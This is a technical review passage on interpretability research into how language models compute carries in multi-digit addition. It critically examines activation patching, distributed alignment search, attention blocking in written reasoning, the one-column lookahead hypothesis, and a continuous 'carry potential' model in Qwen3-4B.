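Dalton trained the search on 1,024 pairs at four layers and two positions, then used another 256 tuning pairs to choose the layer, the position and the best of three training runs. In both SFT and Full, the best choice was layer 7, just before the calculation of the target column. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer once in SFT (1.6%) and eight times in Full (12.5%). In SFT it also damaged other digits in more than a third of the pairs. Each learned subspace used about half of the 4,096 dimensions. A variable with only two values should need far fewer, so the search probably didn't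 isolate such a variable.

Activation patching requires no learned subspace. Dalton used it to replace the complete activation vectors over a short stretch of text, and chose the layer and stretch length by trying 93 combinations (31 layers, with stretches of one, two or eight tokens) on 16 problems. The main test used layer 27 and the eight tokens just before the target column's calculation. On 64 new pairs, patching never produced the predicted answer, and on average it didn't make the predicted digit more likely. With so many combinations tested on so few problems, the selected one could easily have scored best by chance.

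Dalton also tried the patch on 15 pairs taken from reasoning that the models had written themselves. When the activations came from the same checkpoint, the patch raised the odds of the predicted digit by about a third. The odds of the complete predicted answer rose much less. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the controlled test had failed and the sample is small.

### Why the carry did not move

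The swaps may have missed places where the model could still find the original carry. In the DAS experiment, the carry appears twice in the text, at the end of the line for the units and in the sentence right before the chosen position. When the model works on the tens, its attention heads can still read both mentions, as well as the digits 3 and 4, because a swap at one position doesn't change the activations at earlier tokens.

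Patching at layer 27 has a further weakness. Later tokens can read the replaced activations only in the last few of the 32 layers, and read the original ones in every layer before that. If the model picks up a written carry in its early or middle layers, the patch comes too late to change what it picks up.

Dalton mentions non-linear coding as another possibility. It could explain why steering failed, and perhaps why DAS did too, but it can't by itself explain the patching result, because replacing a complete vector transfers everything in it, however it is coded. Either the carry must have been available outside the eight tokens, or the model must have already used it before layer 27. *The Shape of Addition* reports that pushing final-layer activations in Qwen3-4B along a carry direction changes the digit, so linear control of something like a carry is possible in at least one model.

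DAS may also have missed a subspace that exists. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and 1,024 pairs are few compared with the 34,400 that Sutter and colleagues used for their much smaller swap in Llama. Wu and colleagues warn that training can get stuck in a poor solution, and that a failure to find a match may be the fault of the search. Dalton's swaps succeeded in only 3.1% of cases for SFT and 9.4% for Full on the tuning pairs, so poor generalisation from those pairs to the new ones can't explain the result. Accuracy on the 1,024 training pairs would show whether the search had memorised them or never learned the swap.

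The method can work on a model of this size. Wu and colleagues gave the 7B model Alpaca a price range and an amount, and asked whether the amount lay within the range. Alpaca was correct about 85% of the time. The researchers tested two yes-or-no variables: whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Swapping them gave the predicted answer at least as often as Alpaca answered correctly without swaps. The best swaps for two other algorithms that would also solve the task, such as measuring the distance from the middle of the range, reached only about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

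A search for the wrong algorithm can thus end up close to its floor, and Dalton's floor is zero. The worked solutions make the wrong algorithm less likely because they spell out the schoolbook method, but the model could still add the two operands directly and use the written steps only as a format. Training the same search to move one of the operands' digits would be a useful control. If that worked with 1,024 pairs, a lack of training would no longer be a good explanation for the failure to control the carry.

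Carries were also hard to control in another model, with a different way of training. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) used the two-digit sums from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. In Gemma-2 2B, they trained a small subspace together with a rule that sets the carry to a requested value without a source problem. The model gave the requested answer 63.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. Swaps from real source problems reached 50.8%. The same procedure set the answer's position in multiple-choice questions 94.8% of the time. On the benchmark's own test, their swaps reached 46% in Gemma and 64% in Llama at the best layer, similar to earlier methods. A random subspace scored 26%, about what a swap with no effect should score.

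### Reasoning written by another checkpoint

If the model rereads carries from its own text, changing the text should have a clearer effect than changing one vector. Dalton first had two checkpoints, SFT and Full, write out their reasoning for 100 sums of two or four digits. Each then gave a final answer after reading either its own reasoning or the other's.

| Model that answers | No reasoning | After SFT's reasoning | After Full's reasoning |
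|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Full | 98% | 91% | 95% |

The result depends on which model wrote the reasoning and hardly at all on which model reads it. SFT's reasoning had led to the correct answer on 90 of the sums and Full's on 97, so the models reading it mostly gave the answer it led to. On ten sums, SFT's reasoning was wrong although both models could answer correctly without it. After reading it, SFT repeated the wrong answer on all ten and Full on seven.

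Both models did slightly worse with reasoning than without it, but these sums were easy. In a separate comparison that included six-digit sums, step-by-step reasoning raised Full's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The other two checkpoints did not gain significantly, but Full's gain did not differ significantly from SFT's either. This comparison covers only sums for which the model finished responding both with and without reasoning, which Full did for 63 of the 128 six-digit sums.

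Accuracy fell much further, to between 17% and 22%, when Dalton cut the reasoning text off after two-thirds and asked for the final answer, even though the operands were still in the prompt and both models could add them almost perfectly. Dalton suggests that the partial results in the text shift the model's predictions towards intermediate quantities.

When Dalton asked the models to write answers starting from the rightmost digit, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% in Full and from 81.6% to 22.7% in SFT. This order should make carrying easier, because each carry is settled before the digit that needs it. But the two sets of sums were different, and the format was probably unfamiliar to the models, so the drop is weak evidence about carrying itself.

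These experiments show that the answer follows the text, but not that it follows the carries in particular, because a complete solution also contains the digits of the result.

### Blocking the statements that mention a carry

To examine the carries themselves, Dalton blocked attention to single statements in the reasoning, so that later tokens could not attend to the blocked statement at any layer but could still attend to the rest of the text. In one version of the test, Dalton kept the text fixed and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A statement's importance is the largest average change that blocking it causes in any later statement or in the answer.

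Statements that apply a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", were more important in DPO and Full than in SFT. Formatting and repetitions of the question had little effect in any of the three. Most of the influence was on nearby statements. In Full, blocking a statement changed the predictions for the next one about 65 times as much as those for statements eleven or more steps later. DPO was about as sensitive to blocking as Full but gained nothing from reasoning, so a high importance score doesn't mean that the model uses the statement well.

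In the other version, the models wrote their own continuations of the same reasoning, which Full had produced on four-digit sums. Dalton checked whether the digit in the column that receives the carry changed. Blocking the statement that applies the carry changed this digit hardly more often than blocking a random statement. But the statement before it often includes the carry too, for example as "write down 0, carry over 1". When Dalton blocked both, the digit changed significantly more often in Full than when he blocked a random pair of statements. SFT showed a difference in the same direction, but within the margin of error.

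The share of completely correct answers shows how large the effect is.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Random pair blocked | Both carry statements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Full | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

All nine percentages are multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from 28 sums, although Dalton gives 51 for this analysis. In Full, the gap between the random pair and the carry statements would then be seven sums.

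The damage also went beyond the carry, since blocking the two statements changed digits in other columns and made DPO and Full come to a natural end less often. Dalton counts any change in the matching digit, but a model that had lost only a carry of 1 should write a digit exactly one too low. Counting those errors separately would show how much of the effect comes from the carry.

With these reservations, the results suggest that the model can get a written carry from more than one place. It can attend to the statement that produces the carry or to the one that applies it, so blocking only one does little harm. It can probably also recalculate the carry from the operands, because more than half of the answers were still correct with both statements blocked. These alternatives would also explain why swapping activations at one token, or at eight tokens in a late layer, had so little effect.

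Dalton gives an example that suggests when the model adds a written carry. The example uses the Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but also estimates how the remaining layers would transform the activation. In the line "6+8+1=15", the layer 23 readout just before the result gave 14 a higher probability than 15 in every checkpoint. The network may therefore add the column first and the carry afterwards, as Kruthoff's small networks did. But this is a single case, and the lens was fitted to the model from before the three training stages.

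Editing the text would be a more direct test. If a line says "write 7 and carry 1", an experimenter could change the 1 and any later mention of it to 0, then let the model continue. The next digit should be one lower if the model relies on the written carry, and unchanged if it recalculates the carry from the operands.

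## One-column lookahead as an explanation of failures with many operands

Models with about 7 billion parameters can add two three-digit numbers almost perfectly but fail on nearly every sum of seven. Baeumel and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B such sums with no solved example, and each model answered fewer than 1% correctly. *The Lookahead Limitation* attributes this decline entirely to the models looking only one column ahead for carries. If that is correct, such models never compute a full chain of carries, so researchers will not find one inside them.

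### The rule and three worked sums

Suppose a model is about to write the digit in column $i$. The rule, which Baeumel and colleagues call H1, lets it use the column's own sum $t_i$ and the sum of the next column, $t_{i-1}$. The guessed carry $\hat c_i$ is one of two values:

$$\hat c_i \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,\; \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor \right\} \qquad \hat s_i = (t_i + \hat c_i) \bmod 10$$

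The first value for the carry assumes that no carry comes in from further right, and the second assumes the largest possible one, $c_{\max}$, which is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. If the two values agree, the carry is determined. If they differ, the model picks one of them with equal odds.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so the column total is 13 or 14, depending on whether the units carry. Both totals carry 1 into the hundreds, so the model correctly writes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit of 440.

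In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the tens column totals 9 or 10, depending on the carry from the ones. A model that looks ahead only one column does not use the ones digits when it computes the first digit of the answer. It therefore guesses a carry of 0 or 1 into the hundreds and outputs 3 or 4. The correct answer is 402, so the model is wrong half the time.

In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, and the column total could be from 28 to 31 depending on the carry from the units. The model therefore guesses a carry of 2 or 3 into the hundreds. The hundreds digits sum to 6, so it writes 8 or 9. The correct digit is 9, since the answer is 901.

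The rule makes two separate claims, that the model uses no information beyond the next column and that it guesses at random when this isn't enough. A model could have the first limitation and still guess much better than chance.

### Probes at the first digit

The idea came from an experiment in which Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to predict all three digits of the answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write the hundreds digit. They trained the probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers and tested them on 500 more.

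In Llama-3-8B the probes recovered all three digits, as expected, since the model writes them in a single token. In Mistral and the Gemma models, which write one digit at a time, the probes recovered the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit with less than 24% accuracy at every layer. The researchers concluded that these models do not use the units when they write the hundreds digit.

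The probe result doesn't support that conclusion. The units column affects the hundreds digit only through its carry, so a model could compute that carry exactly and represent nothing else about the units. The best guess for the units digit of the answer would then be 9 without a carry and 0 with one, which is right for 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, compared with 10 for blind guessing. A probe accuracy below 24% is therefore compatible with a model that computes the carry it supposedly ignores. A probe for the units carry itself would have settled the question.

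The first version of the paper also breaks the probe results down by type of sum, and these results do not fit the rule well. Baeumel and colleagues report that the models represent the tens digit relatively well in sums such as 236 + 125 = 361, where the tens digits sum to 5 and a carry from the units makes it 6. If the probes can distinguish such sums from ones where the tens digit stays at 5, the units carry is already available at the first digit. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it is hard to say how accurate the probes are.

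### Five kinds of carry in three-digit sums

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from five sets of 100 two-operand sums, which differ in where a carry starts and how far it travels. The table gives the percentage of hundreds digits the models got right when the prompt contained no solved example. The Gemma-7B figures come from the first version of the paper and the Gemma-2 figures from a later one.

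| Set | Example | Carry | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 231 + 124 = 355 | None | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| DS2 | 236 + 125 = 361 | From the units, stops at the tens | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| DS3 | 246 + 155 = 401 | From the units, through a tens column of 9 | 77 | 68 | 81 | 94 |
| DS4 | 252 + 163 = 415 | From the tens | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
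| DS5 | 256 + 142 = 398 | None, but the tens sum to 9 | 71 | 75 | 86 | 80 |

Nearly all the errors fall in DS3 and DS5, the two sets in which the tens column doesn't determine its own carry. The rule correctly predicts which cases are hard, and a general weakness at arithmetic wouldn't produce this pattern.

But the same two rows also contradict the rule. Guessing the uncertain carry at random would give 50% on both sets, and every model does better. Biased guessing doesn't explain the scores either, because a model that uses only the tens digits can't distinguish the two sets, so its two scores must add up to about 100%. For example, if it added the carry 70% of the time, it would score about 70% on DS3, where the carry is due, and 30% on DS5, where it isn't. The actual totals are 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma-2 2B, 167% for Gemma-7B and 174% for Gemma-2 9B. With 100 sums per set, the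 sampling error on each total is around 6 points.

So all four models use information from the units when the tens sum to 9, but they use it unreliably. Baeumel and colleagues noticed that Gemma-2 9B did better on DS3 than the rule allows, and suggest that it tends to add the carry when unsure. That would explain its 94% on DS3, but it would also push its DS5 score well below 50%, and the model scored 80%.

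If a model takes the units into account correctly in a share $q$ of these sums and guesses blindly in the rest, its two scores add up to $1 + q$, whatever the bias of its guesses. Under this simplified assumption, $q$ is 43% for Gemma-2 2B, 48% for Mistral, 67% for Gemma-7B and 74% for Gemma-2 9B. Within the Gemma-2 family the larger model does much better, which conflicts with the paper's claim that size makes no difference.

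For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that has written 3 tends to continue with 391 instead of 301. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to stay numerically close to the right answer. A simpler explanation is that the model drops the carry from the units, which gives exactly 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that has written 4 tends to continue with 400. An extra carry from the units would have given 408, so the researchers' interpretation fits better here.

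Llama-3-8B got 100% on both DS3 and DS5. In 246 + 155, the hundreds digit depends on the units column, two places away, so Llama looks at least two columns ahead within a single token. The paper's claim about one-column lookahead can therefore only apply to Llama for columns beyond the token it is generating.

### Six-digit sums in Llama 3

To test that, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit numbers. Llama splits each into two three-digit tokens and writes the answer the same way, so it must produce the thousands digit before the hundreds digit. A one-column lookahead past the token would include the hundreds but not the tens or units.

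Each set again has 100 sums. DS6 has no carries and no column that sums to 9, as in 111,234 + 111,514 = 222,748. In DS7 the hundreds carry directly into the thousands, as in 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156. In DS8 the carry starts in the tens and passes through a hundreds column that sums to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. Under the rule, the first two sets are easy and the last is hard.

The paper charts a sharp drop in Llama-3-8B's accuracy at the thousands digit in DS8. It gives numbers for Llama-3-70B, which got the thousands digit right in 79% of DS6, 67% of DS7 and 48% of DS8.

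The order is as predicted, but 79% is a poor result for sums with no carries. The model also missed the leading digit in 30% to 35% of the sums in each set, and in the published examples no carry comes near that digit. Something other than carrying must cause many of these errors, and it may interact with carries in ways that can't be seen in the averages. DS7 also scored 12 points below DS6, although both are easy under the rule. With 100 sums in each set, that gap could be due to chance.

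DS8 has no counterpart to DS5, which would be a set of sums whose hundreds add up to 9 with nothing to carry. Without such a set, the two scores can't be added together. A score of 48% could come from a model that has no information about the tens, or from one that has weak information about them and is biased towards omitting the carry.

### Counting the columns that sum to 9

Next comes the overall accuracy on two operands. Baeumel and colleagues reason that a column sum can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and that the rule fails on only one of them, half the time:

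$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 97.4\%$$

On 5,000 random sums, Gemma-7B wrote the correct first digit 97.1% of the time without a solved example and 98.0% with one, which the paper describes as an almost exact match.

This calculation treats all 19 column sums as equally likely. With random digits, the tens digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases instead of 5.3%, and a coin toss in those cases gives 95% accuracy overall. The figures for random digits, here and below, come from counting digit combinations and do not appear in the paper.

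When the tens sum to 9, a model that sees only the tens does best by always assuming no carry. The units carry in 45% of these cases, so the guess is right in the other 55%, which raises total accuracy to 95.5%. The figure is about 96% on the dataset, where carries are a little rarer because all answers stay below 1,000.

Gemma-7B exceeded the rule's predicted accuracy, and Gemma-2 9B exceeded it by more, scoring 98.8% and 99.2% on the two kinds of prompt. Sampling error on 5,000 sums is about 0.3 points. Both Gemma-2 9B scores also exceed the paper's own figure of 97.4%, although the published abstract by Baeumel and colleagues calls the rule an upper bound on performance. Mistral scores above the prediction on one kind of prompt and below it on the other, and Gemma-2 2B scores below it on both, at 92.2% and 94.6%.

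The two experiments agree with each other much better than with the rule. If Gemma-2 9B makes mistakes only when the tens sum to 9, at the rates in DS3 and DS5, its accuracy on random sums should be about 98.5%. Its measured accuracy without an example was 98.8%.

### Four operands and eleven

The evidence that the rule explains failures comes mostly from sums with more operands. With four operands, the ambiguous endings 7, 8 and 9 cover 9 of the 37 possible tens sums, and the paper's formula gives an accuracy of 87.8%. With random digits, these endings make up 30% of cases, so random guessing on them gives an accuracy of 85%.

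Guessing with equal odds is a strange strategy here, though, because the possible carries are not equally likely. Four random units digits produce a carry of 0 in 7% of cases, 1 in 53%, 2 in 38% and 3 in 2%. A model that used even rough estimates of these odds would rarely be uncertain.

| Tens sum ends in | Carry-in needed for the higher value | How often it occurs | Coin toss is right | Likelier value is right |
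|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | None is large enough | never | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 8 | 2 or 3 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 9 | 1, 2 or 3 | 93% | 50% | 93% |

Each final digit occurs in 10% of sums, so picking the likelier carry is right 95.1% of the time, almost the same as with two operands. Guessing is difficult only in the row for the worked example, where the tens sum to 28. There, the guesser would choose a carry of 2 and write 8 instead of 9.

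For $k$ operands, let $c_1$ be the carry out of the units. The best accuracy available to a model that sees only the tens is

$$A(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{10} \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} \min\big( P(c_1 \ge m),\; P(c_1 < m) \big)$$

Each term covers one final digit of the tens sum, namely $10 - m$, for which the higher carry requires $c_1 \ge m$. The model picks the likelier side and is wrong as often as the other side occurs. (With eleven operands the units can carry at most 9, so the sum stops there.)

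With eleven operands, every final digit of the tens sum except 0 is ambiguous, so the rule tosses a coin in 90% of cases and is right 55% of the time. (The paper prints 54.0%, but its own fraction comes to 55%.) Choosing the more likely value instead is right 91.7% of the time, because the total of a column with more digits is more predictable relative to its range. With eleven digits, the units carry either 4 or 5 in 70% of cases, and the two possible values are equally likely only when the tens sum ends in 5.

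The next table compares these figures with the models' accuracy, in percent, on the first digit when prompted without a solved example. The model figures are from the first version of the paper, which used 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers for each number of operands.

| Operands | Paper's curve | Coin toss, random digits | Likelier carry, random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
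| 2 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 96.6 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 95.1 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 94.5 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 93.8 | 43.6 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 93.1 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 91.7 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

The calculated columns are for a hundreds digit. Many of these sums have four digits, so their first digit is in the thousands and depends on the hundreds column, whose digits run only from 1 to 8 in this dataset. This makes little difference, since the likelier carry in those sums would be right about 94% of the time with four operands and 93% with eleven.

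Short lookahead alone would therefore lower a competent guesser's accuracy by only a few points as the number of operands rises from two to eleven. Almost all of the predicted decline comes from the coin toss, which the researchers assume and do not derive. Their two-operand results are evidence against it, because the models did clearly better than 50% on DS3 and DS5.

It remains possible that models guess well with two operands and badly with more. Anyone with the 5,000 four-operand answers could probably check this by grouping them according to the last digit of the tens sum. Models that guessed the carry at random would find endings of 7, 8 and 9 equally hard, while models that picked the likelier carry would have trouble mainly with 8. The failures could also come from an imprecise estimate of the carry. *The Shape of Addition* finds that when models get a digit wrong in three-number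 sums, the implied carry is often off by one.

The curve is also the wrong kind of evidence for the argument, because Baeumel and colleagues present it as a very precise upper bound, and a model can fall below an upper bound for any reason. The bound doesn't always hold, either. With one solved example in the prompt, Gemma-7B reached 96.5%, 90.7% and 83.9% on three, four and five operands, against 92.8%, 87.8% and 82.6% on the paper's curve.

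### Digits that need no lookahead

The researchers acknowledge that the models fall short of the curve with 8 to 11 operands, and suspect that such sums are rare in training data. But Gemma-7B was already 8 percentage points below the curve with three operands, and with seven it scored 35.7%, compared with 71.9% on the curve.

With eleven operands, the models no longer follow anything like the rule. The paper's table labels the digit as the hundreds digit even for four-digit answers, so it is unclear which digit it measures, but either reading supports this conclusion. If it is the first digit, as the accompanying plots indicate, a program that always wrote 5 would be right about 49% of the time, because the sum of eleven such numbers averages about 5,500. The models were right only 5% and 12% of the time. If it is the hundreds digit, Gemma's 12% is about what random digits would score.

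The last digit gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Nothing lies to the right of the units, so a model that has reached that column needs no lookahead, and a one-column rule should never fail there. Yet accuracy on the last digit fell faster than on the first. Mistral got it right in 95% of sums with two operands, 79% with three, 64% with four and 33% with six. Gemma-7B went from 98% to 75%, 58% and 21%. (If the table counts digits from the left, the figure for a four-digit answer belongs to the tens. One column of lookahead is enough there too, because the units receive no carry.)

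An early mistake can cause errors in later digits, as it did when a model continued with 400 instead of 398. But a wrong first digit can't explain most of these errors. With five operands, Gemma-7B wrote the correct first digit in 80% of sums and the correct last digit in 40%, so in at least 40% of sums the first digit was right and the last one wrong. The same calculation gives at least 23% for Mistral.

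So the models have trouble adding up a column of several digits. Their accuracy on complete answers fits this reading. If the coin toss were the only source of error, a model would get about 72% of four-operand sums right, since only the thousands and hundreds digits could be wrong. Mistral got 42% of these sums right and Gemma-7B 38%.

Testing models on sums with small digits could measure the size of this problem directly. In 111 + 212 + 121 + 213 = 657, no column carries, and the tens and hundreds columns are too small to produce a carry whatever they receive from the right. The rule predicts no errors on such sums, however many operands they have, as long as no column sum is ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues separate their sums by type of carry only for two operands, so their results can't show how often models fail on sums like this one.

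### A swap in Gemma-2 9B

Almost all of this evidence comes from model answers and probes, and the published abstract mentions no other kind. One version of the paper adds an interchange intervention to test whether the tens neurons in Gemma affect the hundreds digit, a question that *Modular Arithmetic* left open.

Baeumel and colleagues used 200 pairs of sums, each made up of a base and a source. In their example, the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry. Just before Gemma-2 9B wrote its first digit for the base, they replaced the activations of the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 with those from the source. On average, the probability of the base's first digit (5 in the example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher (6) rose by 48.8 points.

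The 6 is not the first digit of either answer, so the swap can't have copied it from the source, and almost all the displaced probability went to the digit that a carry would produce. This doesn't show that these neurons hold a carry, because they may hold the tens digits or their sum, which a later layer turns into a carry. The swap also produces only about half of the effect, which suggests that the model has other ways to get the same information.

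The swap shows that Gemma looks at least one column ahead, but no swap of the tens neurons can test the paper's claim that it looks at most one column ahead. The researchers also point to the missing group of units neurons in Gemma, but they reused the neuron groups from *Modular Arithmetic*. Those groups were selected using sums without carries, so the selection could have missed neurons that respond to a carry.

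A more relevant test would compare the model's probabilities for the first digit of two sums, which requires no access to the network's internals. The operands in 347 + 251 = 598 and 347 + 255 = 602 differ only in one units digit, and the tens digits add up to 9 in both. If the probabilities shift from 5 towards 6 between the first sum and the second, the model uses the units digits. The results on DS3 and DS5 suggest that the probabilities would shift, but not enough for the model to predict the first digit reliably.

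Other work also suggests that carries can travel further than one column. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report from a causal analysis that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carrying, and that each handles carries of a different length. They attribute failures on long sums to these heads not attending to the whole sequence. This would also limit lookahead, but less strictly than a one-column limit, and short cascades would succeed more often than long ones.

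Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether the limit applies to subtraction or to tasks outside arithmetic, and whether training on sums that require deeper lookahead would remove it. The models they studied date from 2023 and 2024, but borderline carries still account for many of the errors that newer models make on long sums.

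## A continuous carry estimate in sums of three or more numbers

*The Shape of Addition* argues that a model adding three or more numbers estimates, for each digit, how close all the columns to the right come to producing a carry. On this view, the model writes a wrong digit when a small error moves the estimate across a threshold.

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that writes one digit per token, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They ended each answer at its first wrong digit, so no earlier mistake could affect the digits they analysed. Much of the analysis concerns the fifth digit of the answer. For that digit, they balanced the sums so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 were equally common.

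### The carry potential

The estimated quantity is the carry potential. For column $i$ it adds up the column sums to the right, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{t_{i-j}}{10^{j}} \qquad c_i = \lfloor \Phi_i \rfloor$$

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Its whole part is the carry, 1, which raises the hundreds digit from 5 to 6 and gives 651.

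Dropping the hundreds digits and adding what remains gives the same number: 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds. The decimals are therefore the last two digits of the answer. A column is close to a threshold when the next two digits of the correct answer are 99 or 00, so you can find the risky columns without looking inside the network.

One of the paper's sample errors, from a sum of 12-digit numbers, contains such a column. The correct answer to 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 is 1315288899060, but the model wrote 1315289000060. The first wrong digit is in column 6, where the model wrote 9 instead of 8, as if the carry were 1. The digits in that column sum to 18, and the six columns to the right add up to 899,060, so the potential is 0.899 and the correct carry is 0.

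### Paths between digits

The researchers plotted Qwen's final-layer activations for these cases in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The points form ten regions, one for each digit the model writes, and each region contains three bands, one for each value of the carry.

Points whose column sums end in the same digit lie along a path through several regions. The path for sums ending in 1 starts in the region for 1, where the carry is 0, continues to the region for 2, where the carry is 1, and ends in the region for 3, where the carry is 2. Position along the path follows the potential, so a column with a potential of 0.9 lies nearer to the next region than one with a potential of 0.1. Most errors occur at points between regions.

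UMAP can distort distances, so the researchers also measured distances between the original vectors, which have 2,560 coordinates. These distances followed the potential in the same way, except on the paths for column sums ending in 8 and 9. Those paths have to cross from the region for 9 to the region for 0, which is far away.

The bands are weaker evidence of a carry than they appear, because a network that kept only the finished digit and the column sum would show the same three bands. Among correct answers, which are the large majority, columns in the region for 4 have sums ending in 4 when the carry is 0, in 3 when it is 1, and in 2 when it is 2.

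Linear probes on the final layer recovered the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy, the carry with 96.8% and the correct digit of the answer with 94.9%. A probe for the digit the model was about to write reached 98.8%. The 94.9% is weak evidence that the model represents the correct digit when it writes a wrong one, because most of its digits are right and a probe that copied its output would also score well. The correction experiments described below give a better measure, because they count how many wrong digits a probe can repair.

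### A noisy estimate

The noise model assumes that the network adds up the current column correctly and works with an estimate of the potential, $\hat\Phi = \Phi + \epsilon$. The error $\epsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The network then rounds the estimate down to get its carry. If $f$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the chance of a carry that is off by one is

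$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{f}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-f}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The left term is the chance that the estimate falls below the true carry, and the right term is the chance that it reaches the next whole number. Errors should be common near whole numbers and rare halfway between them, which Wen and colleagues call a bathtub shape.

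Qwen's rate of off-by-one errors has this shape. The best fit gives $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and accounts for 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). At this noise level, the formula gives error rates of 50% at a potential of 1.00, 16% at 0.95 and 2% at 0.90. The sample error above, at 0.899, is therefore unusual but not surprising. The curve fits the interior columns best. The first and last digits of the answer follow different curves, and the units column has no column to its right, so it has no incoming carry to estimate.

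$\sigma$ measures how much the model's error varies from one sum to another for reasons that the potential doesn't capture, which could include the particular digits in a column. Calling this "noise" is slightly misleading, because the researchers always took the most probable digit, so the same sum produces the same answer every time.

The formula also makes the error rate depend only on the potential, but the researchers argue that the distance between the regions for 9 and 0 makes slips between these two digits unlikely. If so, columns whose sum ends in 9 should rarely confuse a carry of 0 with a carry of 1, even at a potential of 0.99. Comparing their error rates with those of other columns at the same potential would show which claim should be revised.

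### Steering at the last layer

If position along a path represents the carry, then pushing an activation along it should change the digit. The researchers tried this on the path for column sums ending in 3. They averaged the activations of columns where the model correctly wrote 4 with a carry of 1 ($\mu_a$) and of columns where it correctly wrote 5 with a carry of 2 ($\mu_b$). Then they pushed single activations in the direction from one average to the other:

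$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\frac{\mu_b - \mu_a}{\lVert \mu_b - \mu_a \rVert}$$

The table shows the strength $\alpha$ at which each of four examples switched between 4 and 5.

| Correct digit | Digit written | Correct carry | Potential | Push needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.62 | about +0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | about +0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.96 | about −0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2.36 | about −0.5 |

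The two errors needed smaller pushes than the two correct digits, as the researchers had predicted. They conclude that position along the carry direction determines the digit.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the push comes after the final layer. A carry matters only if the network then adds it to the column sum, and at that point the network only rescales the vector and compares it with the ten digits. The two averages also differ in the digit the model writes, so a push from "4" towards "5" should turn a 4 into a 5 whether or not the push contains a carry. The two errors probably needed smaller pushes because the model was almost undecided between 4 and 5 in those cases.

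The swaps in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* had the same weakness, and the paper suggests fixing it by using pairs whose column sums differ modulo 10. In Qwen, one could take the direction from "4 with a carry of 1" to "5 with a carry of 1", which raises the column sum from 3 to 4 and keeps the carry the same. If this direction turns a 4 into a 5 as easily as the original push did, the original push moved the digit rather than the carry.

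An earlier layer would also be a better place to intervene. In Qwen, probes for the column sum and the digits improve abruptly at layer 24, where the estimate of the potential also becomes accurate. The logit lens, which applies the output step early, doesn't find the digit until about layer 30. Between these layers, the network seems to hold the information needed to produce the digit but not to have turned it into an output yet. An intervention there that changed the carry but not the column sum would be much stronger evidence. Probes on the separate parts of each layer suggest that attention writes the carry, since accuracy jumps in the attention outputs and the MLP outputs mostly follow.

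### Correcting digits with decoded carries

The researchers also tried to repair Qwen's answers using two probes on its final layer. One decodes the last digit of the column sum, and the other estimates the potential. The procedure checks whether any plausible carry explains the digit Qwen wrote. If none does, it replaces the digit with the decoded column sum plus the decoded carry.

Suppose the model writes 9 and the decoded column sum ends in 8, as it should have in the sample error. If the estimated potential is 0.85 and the tolerance is 0.1, the true potential could lie between 0.75 and 0.95. Only a carry of 0 is plausible, so the procedure changes the 9 to an 8. If the estimate is 0.93 instead, the range includes 1.0, so a carry of 1 is also plausible and the procedure leaves the wrong 9 unchanged.

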